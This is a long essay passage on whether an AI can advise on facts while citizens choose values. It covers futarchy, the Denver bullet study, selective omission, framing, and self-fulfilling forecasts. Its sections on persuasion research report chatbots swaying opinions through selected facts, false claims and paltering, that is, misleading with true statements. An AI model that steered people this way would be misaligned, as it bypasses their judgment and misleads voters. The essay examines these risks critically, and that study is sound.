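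Prijić-Samaržija raised a related worry that changed Christiano's mind. He had thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell. He now finds that picture of democracy unattractive. He accepts that citizens need reasonable confidence that others are pursuing the citizens' aims, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence.

Christiano had resisted this requirement because it seemed to demand expert knowledge from everyone. Prijić-Samaržija pointed out that the four mechanisms can also inform citizens. If a party relies on seriously deficient science, rival experts have good reason to object loudly, and voters can notice the objections without understanding the science. Christiano admits that this only protects citizens against serious deficiencies. If respectable economists disagreed about the Full Employment Party, voters would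 still not know whom to believe.

An AI with a good record would help voters somewhat. Suppose unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, and the AI estimates that it would have reached 12% under the rival party's programme. Voters then have a reason to think the government did well, without studying economics. But nobody can check the 12%, so voters' confidence in it depends on how well the AI has estimated the effects of policies elsewhere.

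Brennan also doubts that voters reason any better about values than about facts, because they have the same biases and party loyalties in both and as little incentive to think carefully. He adds that many students in introductory political philosophy courses can't grasp the basic issues even when their grades depend on it.

The point about bias is plausible, but the students are weak evidence. A resident who would fail an exam on theories of justice may still know better than anyone how much the noise outside her bedroom bothers her. Christiano agrees that people are highly fallible and biased about justice, but he uses this to argue for equality. If everyone tends to see the common good from their own position, a select group would probably neglect the interests of those it left out. Brennan's objection therefore gives no reason to expect that anyone else would choose aims more fairly.

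His last objection is harder to answer. Real parties offer choices such as protecting the environment or promoting growth, and voters can't reasonably choose without knowing how much of one they would have to give up for the other. They therefore need facts before they choose their aims, which an AI could supply, but only if citizens set their aims after seeing its forecasts.

### Futarchy and the problem of writing down welfare

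Robin Hanson's proposal, futarchy, is the strictest version of the division of labour. Voters elect representatives who write a formula for measuring welfare. For each proposed policy, traders in a decision market bet on how high measured welfare will be with and without it. The government adopts the policy if the market prices clearly favour it, and the organisers cancel the bets on the option the government rejected.

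On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that current politics mixes facts with values because every candidate and bill combines opinions on both. People choose politicians partly for their values but get the politicians' views on facts as well. Under futarchy, an election could completely change the values behind policy without changing the factual estimates.

Christiano's legislators can ask what citizens meant by a vague aim. Futarchy's traders have no reason to, because their winnings depend only on the formula. Suppose the town's formula counts each hour of travel saved as 1 point and each death averted as 200,000 points. A plan to send lorries through a residential street at night would save 300,000 hours and cause no deaths. Traders would expect it to raise measured welfare by 300,000 points, and the town would adopt it even if it kept 2,000 people awake.

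The town could add sleep to the formula, but then somebody would have to decide how many hours of travel a night's sleep is worth. The same problem would arise for asthma, shop revenue, and whether children can play outside. Somebody would also have to decide whether a visitor's hour counts as much as a resident's, and whether a death in 2060 counts as much as one next year. If the formula had no upper limit on what an outcome could be worth, enough saved minutes could justify violating anyone's rights.

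The town could correct the formula whenever it produced a bad result, but a bet on welfare in twenty years needs a definition of welfare that will still apply then. If voters keep changing the formula, traders have to predict those changes as well as traffic.

Hanson thinks good decisions require giving over 90% of the attention to facts, though he gives no evidence for the figure. The difficulty of writing a formula for even a small town suggests that the work on values would be harder than he implies.

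He also offers a reason why people resist methods like his. When a dispute is openly about values, the two sides look alike to an outsider, and neither can easily justify crushing the other. If people can also claim that their opponents are ignoring the facts, they feel entitled to win. So they avoid methods of estimating facts that they can't adjust to get the answer they want. This probably describes some people. But a resident who objects to the lorries has a better reason to resist futarchy, since the formula leaves out something she cares about.

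### Learning what you want from what it costs

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that people can settle their ends first and look for means afterwards. In his 1939 book *Theory of Valuation*, he borrowed a story by the essayist Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey argued that this is absurd only because they value the pork without regard to what it takes to get it. Sensible people judge an end together with its means, and may stop wanting it when they find out what it involves.

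Henry Richardson, a philosopher influenced by Dewey, argues that people can reason even about their ultimate aims, often by making a vague aim more specific. The town's residents might begin with "safe streets" and realise, after looking at several plans, that they want streets where a ten-year-old can cycle to school. A plan that prevented the same number of deaths by keeping children off the roads would meet the original aim but not the new one. Richardson criticises cost-benefit analysis for taking people's preferences as given, because he thinks intelligent deliberation requires being ready to revise them as information comes in.

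Someone who wants to settle values first can reply that the residents had always wanted children to be able to cycle and just hadn't mentioned it. That must often be true. If a forecast shows Ann that three of the five people saved would be children, she may just apply a value she already had. In other cases it is hard to believe that people had a definite preference before the question came up. Few people have a view on how many hours of travel a night's sleep is worth until they have to choose.

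Whichever explanation is right, town residents who state their aims before seeing any forecasts will leave out things they would have included afterwards. The government in Edenhofer and Kowarsch's bioenergy example had the same problem when it learned that its cheapest climate policy would raise food prices.

### Why a weight needs a range

Decision analysts, who help organisations make difficult choices with explicit models, have a more technical reason for not fixing weights first. They often score an option a with the formula

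V(a) = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ(a)

For each outcome i, the score vᵢ(a) runs from 0 for the worst option being compared to 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. In the speed limit example, the lower limit scores 1 on deaths and 0 on travel time, and the old limit scores the reverse. The value of the lower limit therefore equals the weight on deaths, and a resident should support it if that weight is above one half.

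We can work out the weights from how many extra hours of travel each resident would accept to avert one death. Ann would accept 100,000 and Bob 500,000. The lower limit adds 1,000,000 hours of travel in every row of the table.

| | Deaths averted | Worth in hours | Weight on deaths | Weight on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 500,000 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bob | 5 | 2,500,000 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| Bob | 1 | 500,000 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

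Bob gives deaths much more weight than time if the lower limit prevents 5 deaths, but less weight than time if it prevents only 1, even though his values haven't changed. His weights for 1 death are the same as Ann's were for 5, although he values preventing a death five times as much as she does.

The question "Do lives matter more than time?" therefore has no answer until people know how many lives and how much time are at stake. Suppose Bob tells a survey, before the AI makes its forecast, that lives deserve 70% of the weight. If the AI then predicts that the lower limit would avert 1 death, Bob would oppose it, but an official who used his survey answer would count him as supporting it. A better question is "Which matters more to you, averting these 5 deaths or saving these 1,000,000 hours?"

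People don't make the correction by themselves. In a 1993 experiment, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people who stated the importance of each attribute hardly adjusted their answers when the range of outcomes changed.

A rate such as 200,000 hours per death avoids most of this problem because the amounts being compared are explicit. But the same rate may not hold for every amount. Losing 20 seconds a day is barely noticeable, while losing 20 minutes a day would mean less time with one's family. Bob could reasonably give up 500,000 hours per death when everyone loses seconds but refuse that rate when everyone loses minutes. Christiano's citizens could in principle write a trade-off schedule covering every amount, but they can think carefully about only a few, and they need a forecast to know which amounts to consider.

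### The Denver bullet study

The best-known attempt to separate facts from values in a real political dispute was about police bullets. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe it in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In 1974 the police department in Denver, Colorado, decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, arguing that they had too little "stopping effectiveness", meaning that a person who had been shot could often still shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He said it would flatten on impact, making it more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to pass through him or ricochet.

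The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-points were "dum-dum" bullets, which were outlawed, and that they caused worse injuries. *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) was a proposal to ban them. The city held public hearings, and both sides looked for ballistics experts to support them.

*An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* (Dobbyn, Bruchey and Shubin, 1975), a report for the Department of Justice, describes the same argument in police forces across the United States. Some of the claims were factual and testable. The report found that a jacketed hollow-point bullet at 335 metres per second was less of a ricochet hazard than a round-nosed lead bullet at the same speed, as the Denver chief would have expected. But hollow-points began to flatten only above 215 metres per second, so whether his claim about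 flattening was true depended on the gun and the cartridge.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought that policy makers and ballistics experts in Denver were doing each other's jobs. The policy makers were arguing about ballistics, which they weren't qualified to judge, and the experts were recommending policy, which they did badly. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, it was unclear whether they disagreed about what a bullet would do or about what it ought to do.

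Hammond and Adelman first found out what mattered to the policy makers, which came down to three attributes: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each attribute, without being asked which bullet the city should buy. If we score every attribute so that higher is better, the overall score of a bullet is

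Score = w₁ × stopping effectiveness + w₂ × low risk of serious injury + w₃ × safety of bystanders

Policy makers were responsible for judging the weights, and experts for judging the ratings. Hammond and Adelman used equal weights (w = 1/3) in the final calculation.

The calculation identified a bullet that was better than the old one on all three attributes. The police department and city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

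The new bullet was better than the old one on all three attributes, so anyone who cared about them had reason to prefer it, whatever weights they gave them. The weights mattered only for choosing between the new bullet and other possible replacements. The method succeeded largely because it gave the two sides an option that both could accept without sacrifice. There is no such option when a speed limit trades deaths against travel time.

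Acceptance also doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. They were experts' judgments, and a single city has too few police shootings to test them properly.

### The value judgments inside the calculation

Equal weights favoured one side of the argument in Denver, although they can look neutral. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so a bullet that did well on one also did well on the other. Counting both gave two thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single consideration and left one third for stopping effectiveness. Two invented bullets, scored out of 100, show how much this could matter.

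| | Stopping effectiveness | Low risk of serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Average of all three | Average if the last two count as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet X | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53 | 60 |
| Bullet Y | 40 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 55 |

Bullet Y wins if injury to suspects and injury to passers-by are listed as separate attributes, for three in total, and bullet X wins if they are merged, leaving two. This doesn't mean the city should have merged them, because they are different harms, and someone may care about both even if the same bullets cause both. But whoever lists them separately and weights them equally has made a value judgment about how much they matter together.

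The meaning of equal weights also depends on how much the options differ on each measure, as with deaths and hours. If all the available bullets posed nearly the same danger to bystanders, equal weighting would give one third of the weight to a trivial difference.

The choice of attributes involved value judgments too. Dobbyn and colleagues measured how well bullets incapacitated people, how they ricocheted, and how they penetrated materials. They wanted to replace myths with "solid fact", yet they wrote that police should choose bullets for their power to incapacitate, "not their lethality", and for the safety of the public. They didn't measure how badly a bullet injured the person it hit, which was what most worried Denver's protesters. An official who used these federal measures in Denver's formula would have settled part of the dispute by leaving out the severity of injuries.

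Even the definition of incapacitation depended on values. Dobbyn and colleagues asked medical experts to imagine an armed criminal who attacks a police officer because he believes that only continued aggression will save his life. The experts judged which wounds would stop him instantly, and the researchers didn't allow pain to count. This standard is reasonable if most police shootings are like that, but it is much less relevant to a suspect who is running away. The claim "This bullet has more stopping power" therefore mixes facts and values, even though the researchers tested it by firing bullets into gelatin.

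Denver's formula also compared only bullets. The city could have asked how often officers should fire, or whether a more effective bullet would make them more willing to shoot. Residents who thought the police shot too many people could not express that view through any of the formula's attributes.

Adelman later concluded that policy makers should make the value judgments, experts should make the factual ones, and analysts should use explicit methods to combine them. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, a later article by Hammond and two colleagues, argues that people who don't use such methods waste knowledge and have unnecessary disputes. The Denver study supports this, since the formula separated value judgments from factual ones, which the public hearings had not done. Anyone can also see the value judgments in the formula, namely the three attributes and their equal weights,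 and ask what would happen if they were different.

### Going back and forth between forecasts and weights

Adelman also recommended showing people the implications of their judgments. If the town did this repeatedly, it could avoid fixing its values too early:

1. Residents say which outcomes they care about, and the AI forecasts them for each option.
2. The AI also lists other outcomes that would change substantially, such as noise, and residents decide whether to add them.
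3. Residents weigh the predicted changes against each other, and the AI shows which option follows from their weights.
4. Residents who dislike the result can change their weights, add an outcome or propose a new option, and the AI updates its forecasts where necessary.

This procedure no longer puts values before facts, but it still makes different parties responsible for them. Dewey and Richardson's objection is about the order, so it doesn't count against the procedure. The AI still has a public track record on its forecasts, and citizens still decide what matters. The town can check that citizens' values aren't affecting the forecasts. If Bob doubles his weight on deaths, the forecast of 5 deaths averted should stay the same. If it changes, something other than evidence has influenced it.

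Residents would also influence what the AI studies, as Christiano wanted. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that the public should help develop and interpret the science behind a policy, as well as take part in the decision. One reason it gives is that policy disputes often depend on whether people accept the science. Residents who had asked for the noise forecast might be more willing to believe it.

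People who can revise their weights can adjust them to get the answer they already wanted. Ann may oppose the lower limit because she enjoys driving fast, and lower her weight on deaths until the formula gives the result she wants. The town could make this harder by comparing her answers across decisions. Suppose Ann supports a pedestrian crossing that would avert 1 death and delay drivers by a total of 150,000 hours. That is more than the 100,000 hours per death she was willing to give up for the speed limit. She would need a reason for the difference, and she might have a good one, for example that the crossing would protect children.

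It can also be hard to tell whether a resident has learned something or merely reacted to the wording. An extra 20 hours over ten years is the same as 20 seconds a day, but Ann may find the first figure much worse than the second.

Finally, the procedure takes time, and Christiano wanted a role that people could combine with work and family. Fifty thousand residents can't go through several rounds for every decision. The town could save the full procedure for its most important choices, or ask a few hundred randomly selected residents to go through it and publish their reasons. The AI could also check whether any weights that participants still consider reasonable would change the result. If none would, they could stop.

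Ann and Bob may still disagree after the last round. Averaging everyone's weights could bring back the problem of the high street trial, so letting people vote on the speed limit itself would be simpler.

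## How advice limited to facts can still steer a decision

Residents who vote directly on the speed limit still depend on what the adviser has told them. Suppose the town's AI is a facts-only adviser whose reports are all true and whose probabilities are calibrated. It could still change the result of the vote by choosing what to report and how to word it. Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict.

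### What the adviser leaves out

In *Science-Based Policymaking*, a philosophy paper about scientific advice to governments, Kurtulmuş (2026) points out that information can change what people do even if their preferences, options and payoffs stay the same. His example is a city that must choose between parks and bike lanes to improve public health. Both would improve health equally, but parks would do more for the economy and bike lanes more for the environment. The city government doesn't know about either of these extra benefits.

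To see how much power this gives the advisers, suppose parks and bike lanes would each bring health benefits worth 10 points to the city. The parks would also bring economic benefits worth 5 points, and the bike lanes would bring environmental benefits worth 3.

| What the advisers report | Parks | Bike lanes | The city's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Health and environment | 10 | 13 | Bike lanes |
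| Health and economy | 15 | 10 | Parks |
| Everything | 15 | 13 | Parks |

Advisers who prefer bike lanes can get them by saying nothing about the economy, even if everything they report is true and the city applies its own values. Kurtulmuş calls this selective preservation of ignorance. He contrasts it with selective sharing, in which advisers pass on only the studies that support one side, as in the tobacco industry's campaign to mislead people about the harms of its products.

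If an adviser must publish its own probabilities, scoring them for accuracy gives some protection against selective sharing of evidence, because one-sided evidence leads to bad forecasts. But scoring can't cover questions on which the adviser makes no forecast.

Leaving out an option can matter as much as leaving out an outcome. Suppose the town could instead rebuild three dangerous junctions at the national government's expense, which would avert 4 deaths and add 200,000 hours of travel. Ann counts each death as 100,000 hours, so she would value the rebuilding at 200,000 hours more than doing nothing. Bob counts each death as 500,000 hours, so he would value it at 1,800,000 hours, compared with 1,500,000 for the lower speed limit. Both would choose the junctions, but if the AI compares only the two speed limits, they will vote for different ones.

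The adviser must also decide how to report uncertainty. Kurtulmuş imagines a coastal city that is considering better sea defences and wants to be moderately cautious. Climate scientists put the chance of a damaging rise in sea level at 10% to 20%, with a best estimate of 15%. Economists put the damage at $90 million to $160 million, with a best estimate of $125 million. The best estimates give an expected loss of 0.15 × 125 = $18.75 million. If each group cautiously raises its figure by a fifth, the expected loss rises 44%, to 0.18 × 150 = $27 million. The combined estimate is then more cautious than the citizens wanted, even though each group applied the level of caution they wanted. An AI could have a similar effect without adjusting anything, by truthfully reporting that the chance may be as high as 20% and the damage as high as $160 million. Readers who multiplied the two would get $32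 million.

Kurtulmuş concludes that someone has to look at all the evidence a government receives, since a one-sided report may do no harm when it is read alongside others. He discusses an Imperial College London model that is often credited with a central role in Britain's early pandemic policy. It projected cases, deaths and demand for intensive care, but left out mental health, education and the economy. How much these omissions mattered depends on what other evidence ministers were reading.

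Critics of expert advice have long complained that neutral-looking reports hide value choices. In *Cartography of policy paths*, a paper on environmental assessments, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) use the political scientist Roger Pielke's term "stealth issue advocates" for researchers whose reports favour a disputed policy without making their value assumptions clear. Researchers can do this by accident, and politicians sometimes want such reports because they lend scientific authority to a policy. A town council could use an AI's forecast for the same purpose.

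### Who chooses the questions and the options

One remedy is to have the AI answer only the questions people ask it, but Kurtulmuş rejects this for human advisers because it gives too much power to whoever asks. A council that wanted a lower speed limit could ask about deaths and injuries but never about travel time. Publishing every question and answer wouldn't solve the problem, because residents would still see only the evidence the council had asked for.

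Kurtulmuş suggests setting rules in advance for what every assessment must cover, such as health costs, economic costs and effects on different social groups. Nobody can foresee everything that will matter, so he treats these rules as a minimum. Opposition politicians could add questions and help choose the advisers. This takes time, and some might ask questions only to embarrass the government, but he thinks the benefits are usually larger. In the town, the cyclists' and drivers' associations could both question the AI. It would answer quickly, so the delay would be short.

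A second advisory body would expose the first one's mistakes and make it obvious that the government had chosen whose advice to follow. But voters would have to decide which body to believe. Kurtulmuş therefore prefers a single body whose members can publish dissenting opinions, as US Supreme Court justices do, and identify evidence the majority left out.

An AI could write such a dissent cheaply. The town could ask a second AI, from a different developer, to list every option and outcome that the first one omitted and that might change someone's vote. This seems the best protection against selective advice, although two AIs that learned from similar data may overlook the same things. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) likewise argues that AI could help courts, legislators and the public find the assumptions behind government experts' conclusions, at much lower cost than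 human specialists. If the list of assumptions were long, someone would also have to pick out the important ones.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose that researchers map alternative policies. The researchers would work with the people affected to describe several combinations of aims and means, including the direct effects, side effects and uncertainties of each. After the government adopts a policy, they would compare its actual consequences with the map and revise the map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions already does this to some extent. A politician with such a map can't easily claim that science left only one option. A map for the town would have included the junctions as well as the two speed limits.

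Nobody can map every possible policy, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that choosing which ones to include is a form of power. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They want the map to cover several disputed aims, and they want policymakers and other affected groups to help select the policies, though somebody must still choose those groups.

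AI could map many more policy options than researchers can now. Large environmental assessments take hundreds of researchers several years, while an AI could forecast the effects of a hundred traffic plans in an afternoon. But residents won't read about a hundred plans, and they will mostly look at the ones at the top of the list. The town could let residents sort the list by how much they value each outcome. The AI would then have less control over the order, but it would still choose which outcomes residents could weigh.

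### The same forecast in different words

A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a problem lead people to make substantively different decisions. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, takes this definition from the philosopher Jamie Kelly. Standard theories of rational choice assume that someone who prefers one option to another will do so under any accurate description.

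The AI can describe the effects of the lower speed limit over ten years in at least two ways:

| | For the whole town | For each resident |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 5 deaths averted | Risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost | 1,000,000 hours | 20 hours, or about 20 seconds a day |

An adviser who wanted the lower limit could say that it would save five lives and take 20 seconds a day from each resident. An opponent could say that it would take a million hours from the town and lower each resident's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Both statements would be true, but each speaker gives the effect that helps their case as a total for the town and the other effect as an amount per resident.

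The AI could avoid this by using the same scale and the same period for both effects. "20 seconds a day" is the time lost each day, but "1 in 10,000" is the reduction in risk over ten years. The daily reduction is only about 1 in 36 million. The AI should also report the rate of 200,000 hours per death averted, which stays the same however the trade is described.

Ivanković thinks framing is a problem for Christiano's division of labour. He wants the experts in that division to include "choice architects", people who know how wording and surroundings influence decisions. If a town's residents choose safety when a question is worded one way and speed when it is worded another, it isn't clear which aim they have given their officials. Somebody has to word the question, so the town can't avoid the problem by refusing to employ choice architects.

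AI can influence opinions in this way without being instructed to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read factually accurate ones by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

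| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries ended up with more liberal opinions than readers of Wikipedia's, by 0.14 standard deviations. The effect is small and comes from an older model and only two events, and Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. The summaries may also have included different facts, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of how facts were framed from the effect of which facts were selected. The result still matters for the division of labour between AI and citizens because the summaries shifted readers' opinions while giving them only facts about the past.

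The best remedy is for the adviser to report its forecast in more than one frame. This works well for numbers, because anyone can check that two versions are equivalent. It is harder to do for a strike, which can be summarised accurately in countless ways. Readers may also remember only the first version they see, so the town could vary the order at random. If residents who saw the whole-town figures first favoured the lower limit and those who saw the individual figures first opposed it, the town would know that opinion was unsettled. It still wouldn't know which opinion to follow, but it could hold a public discussion before the vote.

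### How far facts can move opinions

Chatbots instructed to persuade people are especially effective when they use facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average.

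Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. A chatbot that made many true claims might therefore persuade people about as well as one that mixed in false ones.

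*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

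Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about people's long-term views, but less so about a referendum, where a campaigner only needs the change to last until polling day.

A strategy that is good at changing opinions can be less effective at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after they had talked to a chatbot. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised the share of people who signed by 16 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure voting, which might follow opinions more closely than signing a petition does.

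The chatbots in all these experiments had instructions to persuade, which a facts-only adviser would not have. The results show that somebody could use a large supply of selected facts to persuade people, but not that an adviser would do so unprompted.

A study in which an AI persuader was told to be truthful is a closer test of the town's adviser. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the model was also told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

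Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the theory. In the others, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect, although only about 6% of its claims in this experiment were clearly false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a model might mention a suspicious detail and leave out the ordinary explanation for it. Requiring every statement to be true therefore helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that people end up with true beliefs.

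### Influence that informs and influence that bypasses judgment

A facts-only adviser is supposed to influence people. If the AI raises its forecast from 5 deaths averted to 12 because of new evidence and Ann changes her vote, the division of labour has worked as intended. The adviser has informed her judgment rather than bypassed it if she would keep her new vote after learning what it left out and how else it could have presented the same facts. By this test, the advisers in the parks example bypassed the city's judgment, since the city would have chosen parks if it had known everything. The test doesn't depend on the adviser's intentions, because an accidental omission can also bypass someone's judgment.

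Costello and colleagues' experiments come close to applying this test. After people had talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to below its starting level. In another experiment, people who had talked to a model that argued against the theory mostly kept their new view after corrections. Only the first kind of influence depended on people not knowing something. But these corrections dealt with false claims, and a misleading selection of true ones is harder to correct because a critic has to supply the missing context.

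It is less clear how the test applies to the number of claims an adviser makes. Hackenburg and colleagues' data on human and AI persuaders don't show why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Either could inform people if the claims are accurate and balanced. But people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without judging the claims on it. An adviser could reduce this risk by giving short answers and adding detail when residents ask for it, although short answers leave more out.

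Warnings can help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants in which a short general warning made people less susceptible to political persuasion by chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. But a facts-only adviser has no such intention to disclose, and a general warning might make residents doubt a good forecast as well as a misleading one.

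### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

A self-affecting forecast is one whose publication changes how likely the predicted outcome is. Forecasting that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money, whereas forecasting rain has no effect on the weather. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If drivers hear that a bridge will be jammed, so many may avoid it that traffic flows freely.

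Suppose the AI forecasts how many of the town's drivers will obey the lower limit. Of these drivers, 20% will always obey it and 20% never will. The other 60% will obey it only if they expect more than half of all drivers to do so, and they believe whatever the AI forecasts.

| Share the AI forecasts will obey | Share that then obeys |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% |

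A forecast that 80% of drivers will obey the speed limit would come true, and so would a forecast of 20%. Suppose that if 80% obey, the limit prevents 5 deaths and drivers lose a million hours, as in the original forecast. If only 20% obey, it prevents no deaths, because impatient drivers keep overtaking the slow ones, and drivers lose 250,000 hours. Bob will vote for the limit if he hears the first forecast and against it if he hears the second. If the second forecast leads the town to reject the limit, nobody will learn that the first would also have come true.

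Accuracy rules out forecasts of 60% and 40%, but it gives no reason to choose between 80% and 20%, because both would have no error. An AI that chose 80% because fewer people would die would be relying on a value judgment, even if nearly everyone in the town shared it. As in decision markets, an AI trained only for accuracy might favour whichever outcome was easier to predict. It would then choose 20% if the share of drivers who obey varied more after a forecast of 80%.

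The most honest report would give both outcomes: "About 80% of drivers will obey the limit if most people expect others to, and about 20% if most don't." Residents could then choose an outcome and try to bring it about. The council might ask drivers to pledge publicly to obey the limit, or enforce it strictly for the first month so that people get used to seeing others obey.

This remedy has limits too. Drivers who read both figures still don't know what other drivers will expect, and a newspaper may print only one figure. The AI also has to know how people will react to its forecasts. This is hard to learn because each case shows only what happened after the forecast the AI published.

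Independent advisers help against selection but can make this problem worse. If half of the undecided drivers believed an AI that forecast 80% compliance and the other half believed one that forecast 20%, 50% of all drivers would obey and both forecasts would be wrong. If the town kept a forecast secret until the new limit had been in force for a year, it could check its accuracy without the forecast having influenced anyone, but residents would have to vote without it.

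## Whether the limit to facts can be kept

Even a town that guards against slanted advice could lose its facts-only adviser if the AI gradually began to recommend policies. The limit to facts is stable if none of the AI's makers, its users, or its growing competence creates enough pressure or reason to loosen it. Pressure can lead people to loosen the limit whether or not they should. For example, a company might let its AI recommend policies because customers like direct answers. A reason would justify the change, and there might be one if the AI really did choose better weights than citizens.

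### Where companies and governments draw the line

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

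ChatGPT is therefore not a facts-only adviser. A resident who asks it whether to support the lower speed limit may get a verdict. But a town that built its own adviser on OpenAI's model would count as a developer and could instruct the model never to give verdicts.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which the company says it wants people across the political spectrum to see its model, Claude, as fair and trustworthy. The constitution asks Claude to give balanced information and several perspectives where people disagree about evidence or morals. KnowTechie reports that Claude's standing instructions also tell it not to offer unsolicited political opinions.

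This rule depends on whether people disagree about a claim, not on whether the claim is evaluative. "The lower limit would avert 5 deaths" is a factual claim, but the drivers' association might strongly dispute it. A facts-only adviser would still give its forecast, while an AI that treated every controversial claim as a matter of perspective would only list what each side believes. Anyone who could start a big enough argument could then stop the AI from answering a factual question.

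The US government's rule is closer to the distinction between facts and values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Many Americans regard those ideas as basic fairness, so the order takes a side on a disputed question of value while requiring neutrality.

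Companies feel this kind of pressure. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, connects Anthropic's publicity about neutrality with the administration's campaign against "woke" AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further and describes the company as bringing Claude into line with current political demands. OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper in January 2025, though it still called objectivity a goal (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, 2025). By October it was announcing that ChatGPT shouldn't lean in any direction.

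For now, most of this pressure discourages AI from giving political opinions, which helps keep the adviser to facts. But a company that adopts a rule to please one government or set of customers may drop it to please another. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, argues that these documents aren't real constitutions, because the company that writes one also interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October reorganisation made a fifth, though most of these revisions had nothing to do with politics. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is right to keep its document easy to amend at this stage, but points out that it doesn't say who must approve a change.

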